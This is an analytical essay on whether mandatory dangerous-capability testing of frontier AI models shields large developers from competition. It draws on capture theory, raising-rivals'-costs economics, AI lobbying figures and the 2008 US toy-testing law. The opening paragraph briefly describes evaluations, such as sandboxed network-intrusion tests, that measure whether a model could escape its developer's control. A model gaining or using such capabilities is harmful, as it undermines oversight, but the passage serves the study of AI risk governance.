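# Do Mandatory AI Safety Tests Protect Large Developers from Competition?

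## Mandatory AI testing and the accusation of capture

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or by escaping its developer's control. To test hacking ability, for instance, testers build a sealed-off copy of a company's computer network, leave known security holes in it, and give the model the tools a human intruder would use. They tell it to reach a file on a protected server, repeat the attempt many times, and record how often it succeeds and how much human help it needs. If the model often succeeds without help, its developer has reason to strengthen the safeguards, limit who can use the model, or hold it back. Ordinary checks for errors or offensive language don't measure these risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies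 on promises they made to the US government, makes the same distinction. It gives credit for testing severe risks, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for testing toxicity and bias alone.

Companies began running these tests by choice. In 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for testing models as they grow more capable. Testing becomes a mandated evaluation when a law, or a code with legal effect, requires it of a developer. The lightest laws let developers run the tests themselves but require them to publish the results. Stricter laws require an outside organisation to test the model or audit the developer's work. The strictest forbid release until a public authority has approved the model. A company that already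 tests its models loses little if it must publish the results. An outside audit adds fees and gives outsiders access to its systems, and the company can lose months of sales if it has to wait for approval.

The argument centres on frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Several are incumbents, large developers already established in the market, though a young laboratory can train a frontier model before it has many customers. Some developers sell access to a model that stays on their own computers. Others release open-weight models by publishing their trained parameters, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, so that anyone can run and modify them. Publishing the parameters makes some duties hard to meet. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that open-weight developers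 often cannot monitor how people use a model, and that anyone who holds the parameters can remove its safeguards, frequently with little computing power.

Many laws and bills identify frontier developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute stands in for capability, which is much harder to write into a statute. An exemption threshold is the level of compute, spending or revenue below which a developer is exempt from a duty. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes a national regime that defines high-performance AI partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations.

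### The accusation and the reply

Critics argue that large developers welcome demanding tests because the tests would give them a regulatory moat, which is the protection a firm gains when a rule costs its competitors more than it costs the firm. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, argues that competition gives large developers a motive to seek this protection from the state. Leadership in generative AI has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. These firms can also influence the rules, because legislators depend on them for technical knowledge, including when they write the definitions that decide who bears a duty. The incumbents have already paid the fixed cost of organising politically, while entrepreneurs who have yet to enter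 the market have no lobbyists. If a costly rule burdens rivals more than it burdens the incumbents, the incumbents can charge more or sell more.

The accusation of capture does not require anyone to be lying. The R Street Institute borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's analogy of bootleggers and Baptists, in which Baptists want the legal sale of alcohol banned on moral grounds and bootleggers want the same ban because it removes their competition. In AI policy, the Baptists are sincere safety campaigners, whose arguments make it politically easier for a company to support the same rule for its own reasons. The idea builds on George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that wonder, fear and then legislation have followed new technologies since the printing press, and that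 the resulting laws entrench incumbents because a few organised firms collect the benefits while the burden is spread thinly over everyone else.

All this establishes a motive, but the R Street Institute gives no instance of an AI developer that pressed for a test in order to burden a rival. It concludes only that seeking capture "may be a rational strategy" for incumbents. The accusers have interests too. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, including those from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

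One reply to the accusation is that most such rules exempt small firms. Ball lists the EU's AI Act, a since-rescinded US executive order, and California's bill SB 1047 as measures that impose duties on models above a threshold based on their characteristics. A start-up that trains small models, or builds its product on another company's, would have no frontier model to test under such a rule. Companies with models above the threshold can presumably afford the testing. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs."

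The reply is a good one for small firms, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Ball argues that a line drawn at today's frontier will soon cover a far broader range of models, and eventually smaller firms that might be unable to comply. Computing power gets cheaper each year, so more companies can afford enough of it to cross the line. Ball also notes that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would prefer to regulate the firm instead of the model.

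The most likely threat to an incumbent's prices comes from the companies just behind it and from developers of large open-weight models. Some of these rivals may well train models above the threshold for mandatory testing, and an exemption for five-person start-ups would not help them.

### Two kinds of capture

People use the term regulatory capture for two nearly opposite complaints. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. If the outcome is a weak rule or no rule at all, the industry as a whole gains at the public's expense. If the outcome is a rule too costly for some competitors, the firms that can afford it gain at the expense of customers and of the firms that can't. The accusation against mandatory testing is of the second kind. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI also have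 this kind in mind, while the modern academic literature covers both.

Their definition of capture is fairly strict. It requires both that industry influence produced the test and that the public is worse off as a result. A test that costs small developers more than large ones protects the large ones from competition even if nobody lobbied for it, but that alone does not make it capture. If the test prevents a serious attack, the public might reasonably accept some loss of competition, even if a company had asked for the test out of self-interest.

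A researcher at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by defining its open-source exemption broadly and raising its compute thresholds. Both changes would also spare smaller and open-weight developers, so critics who worry that regulation shields large developers from competition could welcome them. Challengers to the large developers also lobby. Two interviewees independently mentioned the French start-up Mistral and Cédric O, a former high-level French official who joined the company and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it.

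A former congressional staffer described an outcome that fits both complaints. The staffer thought large companies may want their existing practices written into regulation, which would spare them new compliance spending while forcing competitors "to be operating at that level."

### What policy experts said in 2024

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande based their study on 17 interviews, which Wei conducted online in January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people at US think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation, and four staff members of think tanks in the EU and the UK. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered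 most in AI at the time.

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which risks and remedies policymakers discuss, for instance by promoting default standards or warning of an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research and supplying computing power that universities lack |
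| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data while publicising favourable examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to prominent executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content and events held jointly with news outlets |

Agenda-setting is most directly relevant to testing. Some interviewees worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments were in effect setting the agenda for regulation, and that voluntary company practices would become the template for law. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

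Most interviewees feared that the industry's influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies' use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them discounted it. One was the economist who made the remark about billion-dollar training runs. The other, an executive at a US think tank, said that AI developers were not currently trying to build moats because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes call for regulation. One thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first, and another thought that a large company might back a rule for political advantage while its competitors were doing something unpopular. Most did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many disliked how much influence the industry had.

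The answers therefore describe the capture that produces weak rules. They are only weak evidence against the kind in which companies use regulation against their rivals, because the sample was small and not random, and no general-purpose AI regulation was yet in force in the US, the UK or the EU. The think-tank executive's reason also stops applying once developers have products that earn substantial revenue. The interviews record the fears of informed outsiders in early 2024, not companies' own aims. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

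### Research on AI lobbying since then

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and up from 1,332 in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the activity, and most of it came from outside what is usually considered the technology sector. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most such lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). Neither OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, nor Anthropic is among the 31 clients the report lists as the largest.

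Lobbying spending follows a similar order. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The specialist AI companies spend less but are catching up. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, a record for each, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly another $2 million in the second quarter, on subjects that included AI safety standards, and its half-year total exceeded its spending for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). These totals do not show what the money was for, including whether it supported stricter tests or opposed testing altogether.

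In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Most involved shaping public debate or evading existing law. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (in 16% of the articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15%), which are both arguments for fewer rules. The counts depend heavily on which articles the team read, however. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found by systematic search. The two people who labelled each article at first agreed completely on only 21 of the 100, and settled the rest by discussion. More important here, the list has no separate entry for a company that seeks stricter rules to hurt its rivals, so the search was always likely to find capture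 aimed at weaker rules. The closest entry is a dominant firm that uses its position to dictate practices.

Researchers have also studied whether companies sway regulators through the evidence they supply. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, the opposite of what would be expected if industry were swamping officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, although they could not measure the comments' effect.

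Companies may exert influence earlier, when they pay for the research or design the tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that AI companies directly influence the evidence base, and compares some calls to wait for more evidence with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) includes companies' own evaluation frameworks among the technologies used to influence the law. On that view, a company may promote its in-house tests to avoid binding ones, which is nearly the opposite of the moat accusation.

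Election spending shows more directly what some of the industry's money is for. According to CNBC, Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns for a single national framework for AI, spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of the state's RAISE Act. The governor persuaded lawmakers to soften the act's reporting requirements and penalties, and the fund then supported the result. It now cites that support as evidence that it does not oppose state laws. A company's or lobby's endorsement of a safety law therefore means little unless we know which draft it endorsed and how it responded to earlier ones.

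## How a costly standard can profit a firm that must meet it

Economists have a formal account of how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs as well as its competitors', a strategy they call raising rivals' costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman built the standard model. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) presents a short version, and *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), a working paper published in a journal in 1987, gives the full mathematics.

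### A dominant firm and its small rivals

The model has one large producer and a fringe of small ones. No small firm can influence the market price, so each keeps producing until the next unit would cost as much as it sells for. Write S(p, a) for the fringe's total output at price p, where a stands for anything that raises costs, such as the strictness of a product standard. Buyers want D(p) units in all. The large firm can sell whatever the fringe leaves over, which is its residual demand:

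x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Its profit is the gap between the price and its average cost, multiplied by x.

Now suppose the standard becomes stricter while the large firm keeps its output the same. The small firms' costs go up, they supply less at any given price, and buyers bid up the price of what remains. With x fixed, the equation above gives the size of the rise:

dp/da = S_a / (D_p − S_p)

Here S_a is the rate at which fringe output changes as the standard tightens, while D_p and S_p are the rates at which demand and fringe output change with the price. The top and bottom of the fraction are both negative, so the price goes up. The large firm's own total cost rises at a rate C_a, or C_a / x for each unit it sells. It therefore gains if

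S_a / (D_p − S_p) > C_a / x

For the large firm to profit, the standard must raise the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. If the firm sells 50 units, and the standard adds 5 to the price and 2 to its cost per unit, its profit rises by 150. It can usually gain more by adjusting its output.

The price rise depends on how much the standard raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) and on how easily buyers can go elsewhere. If buyers must have the product at any price, they pay the whole increase. If demand and the small firms' supply respond equally strongly to price, buyers pay half of it. If all buyers would leave at the slightest increase, the price can't rise, and the standard is a pure loss to the firm that asked for it. A good substitute that the standard doesn't cover can therefore make the strategy fail.

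One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is the Pennington case, in which a large coal producer allegedly induced the miners' union to drive up wages across the industry. According to the economist Oliver Williamson, large firms relied more on machinery and small ones more on labour, so the same wage increase hurt the small firms more.

The older theory of how a dominant firm attacks its rivals is predatory pricing, in which the firm sells at a loss until they leave and then raises its prices. Because the dominant firm sells more units, it loses money faster than its rivals. It must also finance those losses, and the plan fails unless the rivals leave and stay away. Raising rivals' costs has none of these problems. The small firms cut back and the price rises at once, whether or not any of them leaves. The threat is also more believable, because carrying it out is profitable from the start and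 a legal standard is hard to reverse. Salop and Scheffman suggest that a mandatory product standard could exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

A cost increase that profits the dominant firm can help or hurt its rivals and customers. In the full version of the model, the small firms sometimes earn more after the increase, because the higher price more than makes up for it. Salop and Scheffman call such cases more collusive than predatory. In unusual cases the price can fall. The total welfare of buyers and sellers always falls if the dominant firm doesn't expand its output, but can otherwise rise or fall. That total leaves out any accidents that a safety standard prevents, so a rule that profits a dominant firm in the model may still be a good rule.

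### When the cost is fixed

The fringe model depends on marginal costs, which testing mostly doesn't affect. A developer pays to test the model itself, so testing is a fixed cost, about the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million use the model. A fixed cost gives a company that stays in business no reason to charge more or produce less. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, therefore conclude that raising established rivals' fixed costs alone gives a firm no immediate power to raise its price.

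Fixed costs affect whether a company stays in the market. Hviid and Olczak (2015) developed the theory for this case in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* and cite the cost of complying with regulation as a typical example. A small market with two identical firms is enough to show how it works.

Suppose two firms sell at a price equal to 100 minus the total quantity sold. Each unit costs 20 to make, and each firm also pays a fixed cost of 600, which it can avoid by leaving the market. Each firm chooses its output taking the other's as given (Cournot competition). If the second firm sells q2 units, the first maximizes its profit by selling (80 − q2)/2. When both follow this rule, each sells 80/3, or about 26.7 units, and the price is about 46.7. Each then earns about 711 before its fixed cost and 111 after it.

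A new law requires each firm to run a test costing 150. If both firms stay in the market, each loses 39. If the second firm leaves, the first can act as a monopolist, selling 40 units at a price of 60 and earning 1,600. After paying 600 in fixed costs and 150 for the test, it keeps 850.

| Situation | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 46.7 | 111 | 111 |
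| Both must test, second firm leaves | 60 | 850 | 0 |
| Only the first firm must test, both stay | 46.7 | −39 | 111 |
| Fixed cost of 400 instead of 600, no test | 46.7 | 311 | 311 |
| Fixed cost of 400 instead of 600, both test | 46.7 | 161 | 161 |

The test costs both firms the same, yet it multiplies the survivor's profit by more than seven. The survivor gains from any test that costs it less than 889. It can gain even if it pays more than its rival. If the test cost the first firm 300 and the second 150, the first would still make 700. Hviid and Olczak stress that this differs from ordinary costs, where a firm usually gains only if its rivals' costs rise by more than its own. They also show that a somewhat less efficient firm can use fixed costs to drive out a more efficient one.

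Customers buy fewer units at a higher price, so their surplus (the most they would have been willing to pay, minus what they do pay) falls from 1,422 to 800. The combined surplus of customers and firms barely changes, going from 1,644 to 1,650, because the second firm is gone and no longer incurs its fixed cost of 600. In this example, the test mostly transfers money from customers to the surviving firm.

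Since the firms are identical, the arithmetic doesn't determine which of them leaves. Hviid and Olczak argue that the firm that didn't lobby for the rule will leave. Nobody would lobby for a cost and then quit because of it, so the rival infers that the lobbying firm means to stay, and gives up. This assumes sophisticated reasoning by the rival. In practice, the firm with more cash, or with other profitable products, seems more likely to outlast the other.

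The last three rows of the table matter just as much for AI. With a fixed cost of 400, both firms can afford the test, so neither leaves, the price stays the same, and each firm is 150 poorer. A company has no selfish reason to want a test that all its serious rivals can pay for. Exempting a rival is worse for the company. If only the first firm has to test, it makes a loss while its rival carries on as before. If the first firm then leaves, its rival gets the monopoly and earns 1,000.

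The gain from removing a rival also depends on how many rivals a firm has. In the same market, a sole seller earns 1,600 before fixed costs, each of two sellers earns 711, each of five 178, and each of six 131. Removing one rival is therefore worth 889 to a firm with a single competitor, but only 47 to a firm with five. Hviid and Olczak prove that the strategy can still be profitable in most standard models of competition among a few firms, because existing firms in a market open to newcomers are already close to breaking even, so a small cost increase is enough to drive one out. But the gain is much smaller, and the other survivors also benefit without having to lobby. The R Street Institute counts five or six companies taking turns in the lead, which suggests that frontier AI is closer to the six-firm case than to a duopoly, unless a test would drive out several developers at once.

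A testing rule may deter new firms from entering even if established ones stay. An established company has already spent much of its money and can't recover it by leaving, so it may keep going as long as sales cover its remaining costs. A newcomer still has every cost ahead of it, including the test. This deterrent effect is hard to observe, since people who decide not to start a company because of the rule may never tell anyone.

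### Who gets the rule they want

A company that would profit from a rule still has to get the government to adopt it. In his classic account, *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries seek to use government's power to coerce for four main purposes: to get subsidies, to keep out new competitors, to weaken substitute products or promote complementary ones, and to fix prices. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. A cash subsidy is less attractive because it draws in newcomers who claim a share. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year, and $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well, except that refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

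Voters put up with this because each loses too little from any one policy to make learning about it worthwhile. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago economics publication, traces this part of the argument to Mancur Olson, who studied why small, compact groups organise more easily than large ones.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He found that in the early 1930s US states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they carried freight over long distances. This fits his theory, but limits were also looser where the roads were better, as we would expect if governments were concerned about road damage. He also studied when states began to license 11 occupations. Fewer than half of his estimates in that study were statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". A fiftieth-anniversary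 reassessment in ProMarket admires the article but lists overclaiming as its most notable weakness.

Stigler observed that small firms have more influence when decisions are made politically than they would in an unregulated market, because they have votes and sympathy out of proportion to their sales. This counts against the simple story that big firms write the rules. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. Exemption thresholds in AI laws seem to come from the same kind of politics.

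Later economists qualified the theory. The Conversable Economist blog post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule with real health or safety benefits can still restrict competition. Requirements to prove that new drugs are safe and effective burden small innovators more than large firms. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their administrative costs led many smaller banks to exit the market.

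Bruce Yandle got the idea of bootleggers and Baptists, which the R Street Institute applied to AI, from working as a government economist in the 1970s. He reviewed proposed regulations to make them cheaper. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983), he recalls that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules and were occasionally afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

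Sixteen years later he added a point that is more useful for judging cases. Bootleggers care about a rule's details, while Baptists care about its principle. A ban on selling alcohol on Sundays suits both groups, but a ban on drinking it would ruin the bootleggers. Yandle (1999), in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, therefore recommends looking for particular features, such as standards that prescribe a technology instead of a result, stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones, and clauses that spare existing producers. His main example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups were pleased, and so were the producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because clean western coal lost much of its advantage. (Steven Puller's later model, in which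 a firm innovates in order to bring a tougher standard down on its rivals, matters more for the EU's code of practice.)

*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) predicts who wins when companies disagree about a rule, which neither of the other theories does. It treats the contest as an auction between producers who would gain from the rule and producers who would lose. Each group is willing to spend up to the amount it has at stake on lobbying, research, litigation and campaign contributions. Consumers are too scattered to take part. If the authority responds to the highest bid, the rule passes only when the first group gains more than the second loses, which means the industry's total profit rises. In the duopoly example, the first firm would bid up to 739 for the test, the second would bid up to 111 against it, and customers would lose 622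 without bidding.

The sponsor's choice of rule depends on how much it must spend to get the rule adopted. Suppose one rule would earn it 100 and cost its rivals 80, while another would earn it 90 and cost them 50. If a believable threat to outspend the rivals is enough, the sponsor prefers the first rule. If it has to spend as much as the rivals stand to lose, it prefers the second, which leaves it 40 instead of 20. For the same reason, Salop and colleagues call keeping out newcomers a "better buy" than attacking established competitors, since newcomers have less to lose and will fight less hard. On this reasoning, critics of AI testing should worry less about a rule that burdens Meta or a well-funded laboratory, which can hire lobbyists, than about one that burdens companies nobody has founded yet.

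The model makes the strong assumptions that the government is passive, consumers are absent, and each group of firms acts as one. If several firms would benefit from a rule, each may leave the lobbying to the others, so the group spends less than the rule is worth to it. Salop and colleagues acknowledge that there was very little evidence on how often companies obtain rules this way. They also point out that a rule can benefit both consumers and a group of producers.

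### Objections from the Chicago school

Chicago School economists, who tend to doubt that firms can gain lasting monopoly power by private means, have criticised the theory of raising rivals' costs since the 1980s. One objection is that if excluding rivals is worth a lot to the dominant firm, avoiding exclusion should be worth a lot to the rivals, and they can outbid it.

Krattenmaker and Salop replied with a numerical example. By excluding its rivals, a firm gains 100, while the rivals lose 50 and consumers lose 75. The exclusion is wasteful because the losses total 125, but the rivals will pay at most 50 to prevent it, and the firm will pay up to 100. Consumers could help the rivals outbid the firm, but each would prefer to let the others pay, so they don't contribute. The rivals also have less at stake because they are defending the modest profits of a competitive market, while the dominant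 firm is bidding for the larger profits of a monopoly.

This did not persuade Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University. *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* (Boudreaux 1990) considers a juice company that tries to buy up all the best oranges. The many orange growers have a strong incentive to tell other juice companies about the plan, and those companies can make their own offers. If one company pays growers $50 a unit to cut off a rival, the rival can offer $51, and the bidding continues until the growers have taken all the profit. Boudreaux's deeper objection is that the theory assumes a firm has gained an artificial advantage over its rivals, which would certainly be profitable, but doesn't explain how the firm gained it.

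These are good objections to private schemes for cornering a supply, the kind Boudreaux had in mind, but they are much weaker when the advantage comes from a law. Growers compete with one another, but a country has only one national legislature, so a developer that dislikes its testing law has no rival legislature to turn to. The source of the advantage is also clear, since a large company spreads the fixed cost of a test over more sales. Stigler, a leading Chicago economist, thought that private devices for keeping out competitors were far less effective than a government licence. A reader can therefore accept the Chicago critique in full and still believe that regulation protects incumbents, as many Chicago economists did.

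Part of the bidding objection also applies to politics. Rivals can lobby for an exemption or against the whole bill, as Mistral reportedly did in the EU, and the cost of the contest reduces the winner's gain. Salop and Scheffman concede that their model leaves out such counterstrategies. Whether a firm still profits from the standard probably varies by law, depending on how well organised the opponents are.

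### Four tests

A large developer's support for mandatory testing doesn't settle whether the tests protect it from competition. Critics treat that support as proof of a scheme, and defenders treat it as proof of good faith, since the company is asking for a burden. The duopoly example shows why the defenders' inference fails, and Hviid and Olczak warn officials that firms may appear to argue against their own interest when they expect the rule to reduce competition.

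Critics also can't infer much from a company's support for a testing law. The company might back the law because it fears an accident, because it already runs the tests and would lose little, because it wants to head off a harsher bill, or because the law would hurt its rivals. Its public statements would be much the same in each case. Opposition is just as ambiguous, since a company may fight a law that would make everyone safer, or one whose exemptions would favour its competitors.

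A suspicious endorsement is not enough to establish capture. Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss count a shift away from the public interest as capture only if it comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). They acknowledge in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) that researchers have had great difficulty demonstrating it. Intent is the hardest part to establish, so it makes sense to begin with what outsiders can check. The theory suggests four questions to ask of any testing rule.

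Whether a costly standard helps a large firm depends partly on whether it costs smaller rivals more relative to their sales or budget. An equal bill is a heavier burden on a smaller firm. It also matters whether the cost is large enough to change any firm's decision to enter or stay in the market. A test that takes 1% of a start-up's budget and 0.01% of a large developer's is a hundred times heavier for the start-up, but it would rarely put anyone out of business.

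A mandatory test can profit large companies only if it applies to the rivals that hold down their prices. If the rule exempts those rivals, or if customers can switch to a foreign or open-weight model that it doesn't cover, the large companies pay for the test and gain nothing from it.

Yandle distinguishes the details of a rule from its principle, so it matters whether large firms backed the costly parts. A company that praises safety testing in general while lobbying to remove outside audits, approval before release and heavy penalties is trying to reduce its own costs, as regulated companies usually do. A company that pushes for the expensive provisions, or for a method that it alone has mastered, gives more reason to suspect that it wants to hold back competitors, although it might sincerely think these requirements necessary.

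The most direct evidence of a testing rule's effect on competition is whether rivals exit, delay their products or shrink, but this evidence is also the slowest to arrive. It has to be compared with what would have happened without the rule, because AI companies fail for many reasons, and a shortage of computing power could easily do more damage than a testing rule. Even if no companies close, the rule may have done harm by deterring others from starting. For a bill that never became law, there are no such effects to measure.

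The answers to the four questions have to be read together. If a rule doesn't burden rivals more heavily, or doesn't reach them, then under the theory large companies have little reason to want it as a way to hurt competitors. Salop and colleagues similarly say of their own model that if a rule is not a plausible way to raise rivals' costs, that explanation for it can be dropped, though this doesn't prove that the rule serves the public. If the rule is costly, reaches rivals and drives some of them out, but the large companies fought its expensive provisions, then it protects them without regulatory capture. Four positive answers would make a strong case that a rule shields large companies from competition and that they helped to create it. The four questions do not measure the harm that the tests prevent.

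## Evidence from toy testing and data protection law

The US Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, a close precedent for mandated AI testing, requires companies to have toys and other children's products tested by accredited laboratories. Small toymakers predicted that it would ruin them, and enough time has passed to check whether they were right.

In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, far more than in earlier years. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, report that most of the toy recalls were for lead and that almost all the toys came from China. Six of the recalls involved Mattel, the largest American toymaker, and covered more than 2 million toys, according to Claims Journal's *Large Toy Maker Mattel Exempt from U.S. Third-Party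 Safety Test* (2009). Mattel later agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty.

Congress responded with strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. It also began requiring anyone who makes or imports a product for children 12 or under to send samples to an accredited laboratory and certify, based on the results, that the product meets the limits. The company must normally repeat the tests at least once a year and whenever it changes the design or materials in a way that could affect safety.

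### What a toy test cost

When it issued its testing rule in 2011, CPSC collected prices from laboratories, invoices and public comments.

| Test | Price |
|---|---|
| Lead in one component | $50 to over $100 in the US, as little as $20 in China |
| Phthalates in one component | $100 to $350 |
| Heavy metals in one surface coating | $60 to $190 |
| One physical or mechanical test of a toy | $50 to $245 |
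| A bicycle | $700 in China, $1,100 in the US |
| A full-size crib (under the standard before 2010) | $750 to $1,200 |

These are small sums, but a toy with several parts and colours needs several tests. One company estimated that shipping, paperwork and the samples that the laboratory destroys add another 15% to 50%, which CPSC thought reasonable. Laboratories often negotiate discounts with large customers but not with small ones. The Handmade Toy Alliance, a group of small toymakers and shops, asked CPSC to make laboratories drop their minimum fee per item.

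The testing fee is the same however many copies of a toy a company sells, so the cost per toy is highest for short production runs. One importer expected to sell at most 100 copies of a handmade German doll. Testing would have cost at least $2,350, or $23.50 a doll, and the importer decided the doll was not worth importing. On a run of 100,000, the same tests would cost about two cents a doll. William John Woods, who makes wooden toys in Maine, told The World (2013) that testing would cost $300 to $400 per toy, with each size and colour counted separately. He put the total at $30,000 a year for about 2,000 toys, or $15 each.

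The CPSC treats a cost above 1% of revenue as significant. By that measure, even a $200 annual test is significant for a $25 toy that sells fewer than 800 units a year.

Some of the early estimates were too high. The CPSC decided in 2009 that wood and most textiles need no lead test, which probably removed part of Woods's bill. The agency also let companies test a component once and use the result for every product that contains it. A small maker of wooden toys with about 1,000 products had expected to pay $1 million for each round of testing. It cut the bill to about $50,000 by testing paints and other components separately.

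### Mattel's own laboratories

The 2008 act allows CPSC to accept a manufacturer's own laboratory as a third party if the laboratory is "firewalled", meaning that safeguards protect its results from company pressure. Mattel pushed hard for this provision while Congress considered the bill. In August 2009 CPSC voted 3–0 to approve seven Mattel laboratories, the first to receive the status, and issued no press release. By 2010 CPSC had accepted 11 firewalled laboratories, nine of them Mattel's.

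Small toymakers were furious. Reason's *Plastic Politics*, an article in a libertarian magazine, made the strongest charge of capture, calling the result a "government-sponsored barrier to competition." It also said Mattel had spent $1 million lobbying for the provision. According to Claims Journal, federal records show that Mattel spent slightly more than that on all its lobbying in 2008, so the amount it spent on the provision is unknown. Consumer advocates objected for a different reason, with Don Mays of Consumers Union telling the San Mateo Daily Journal that the arrangement was "a little bit like the fox guarding the henhouse."

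Mattel answered that it owned its factories, employed qualified testers a few feet from the production lines, and tested more than any other toy company. It also continued to send some products to outside laboratories.

The episode is good evidence that Mattel lobbied to reduce its own costs, but much weaker evidence that it wanted the testing requirement in order to hurt small rivals, because none of these accounts shows it asking Congress for the requirement. The wider industry's conduct is evidence against that motive. The Toy Industry Association announced on the day the act became law that manufacturers were already moving to conform, but the advocacy group Public Citizen accused the industry in a fact sheet of strongly resisting the new requirements from September 2008 onwards. Critics often name Hasbro alongside Mattel. A blog post, *Small Toy-Makers Get Screwed Continued* (2009),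 accuses both companies of writing the act to create a cartel, but it relies on a newspaper column about Mattel's lobbying. First-hand evidence of what Hasbro asked for is lacking.

Still, Yandle recommends looking for clauses that spare established producers, and the 2011 rule contained another such clause. A company that runs its own accredited laboratory needs outside tests only every three years instead of every year. CPSC acknowledged that this option would mostly benefit larger manufacturers and might make smaller ones less competitive.

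### The small makers' protest and the relief of 2011

The small makers did not object to the limits on lead. "All of us support the standards in this law, 100 percent," the founder of the Handmade Toy Alliance told reporters in MPR News' *Some small toy makers not happy with new toy-safety law* (2008). The complaint was about the way companies had to prove compliance. (European law does not require third-party tests for toys, and lets manufacturers verify their own.)

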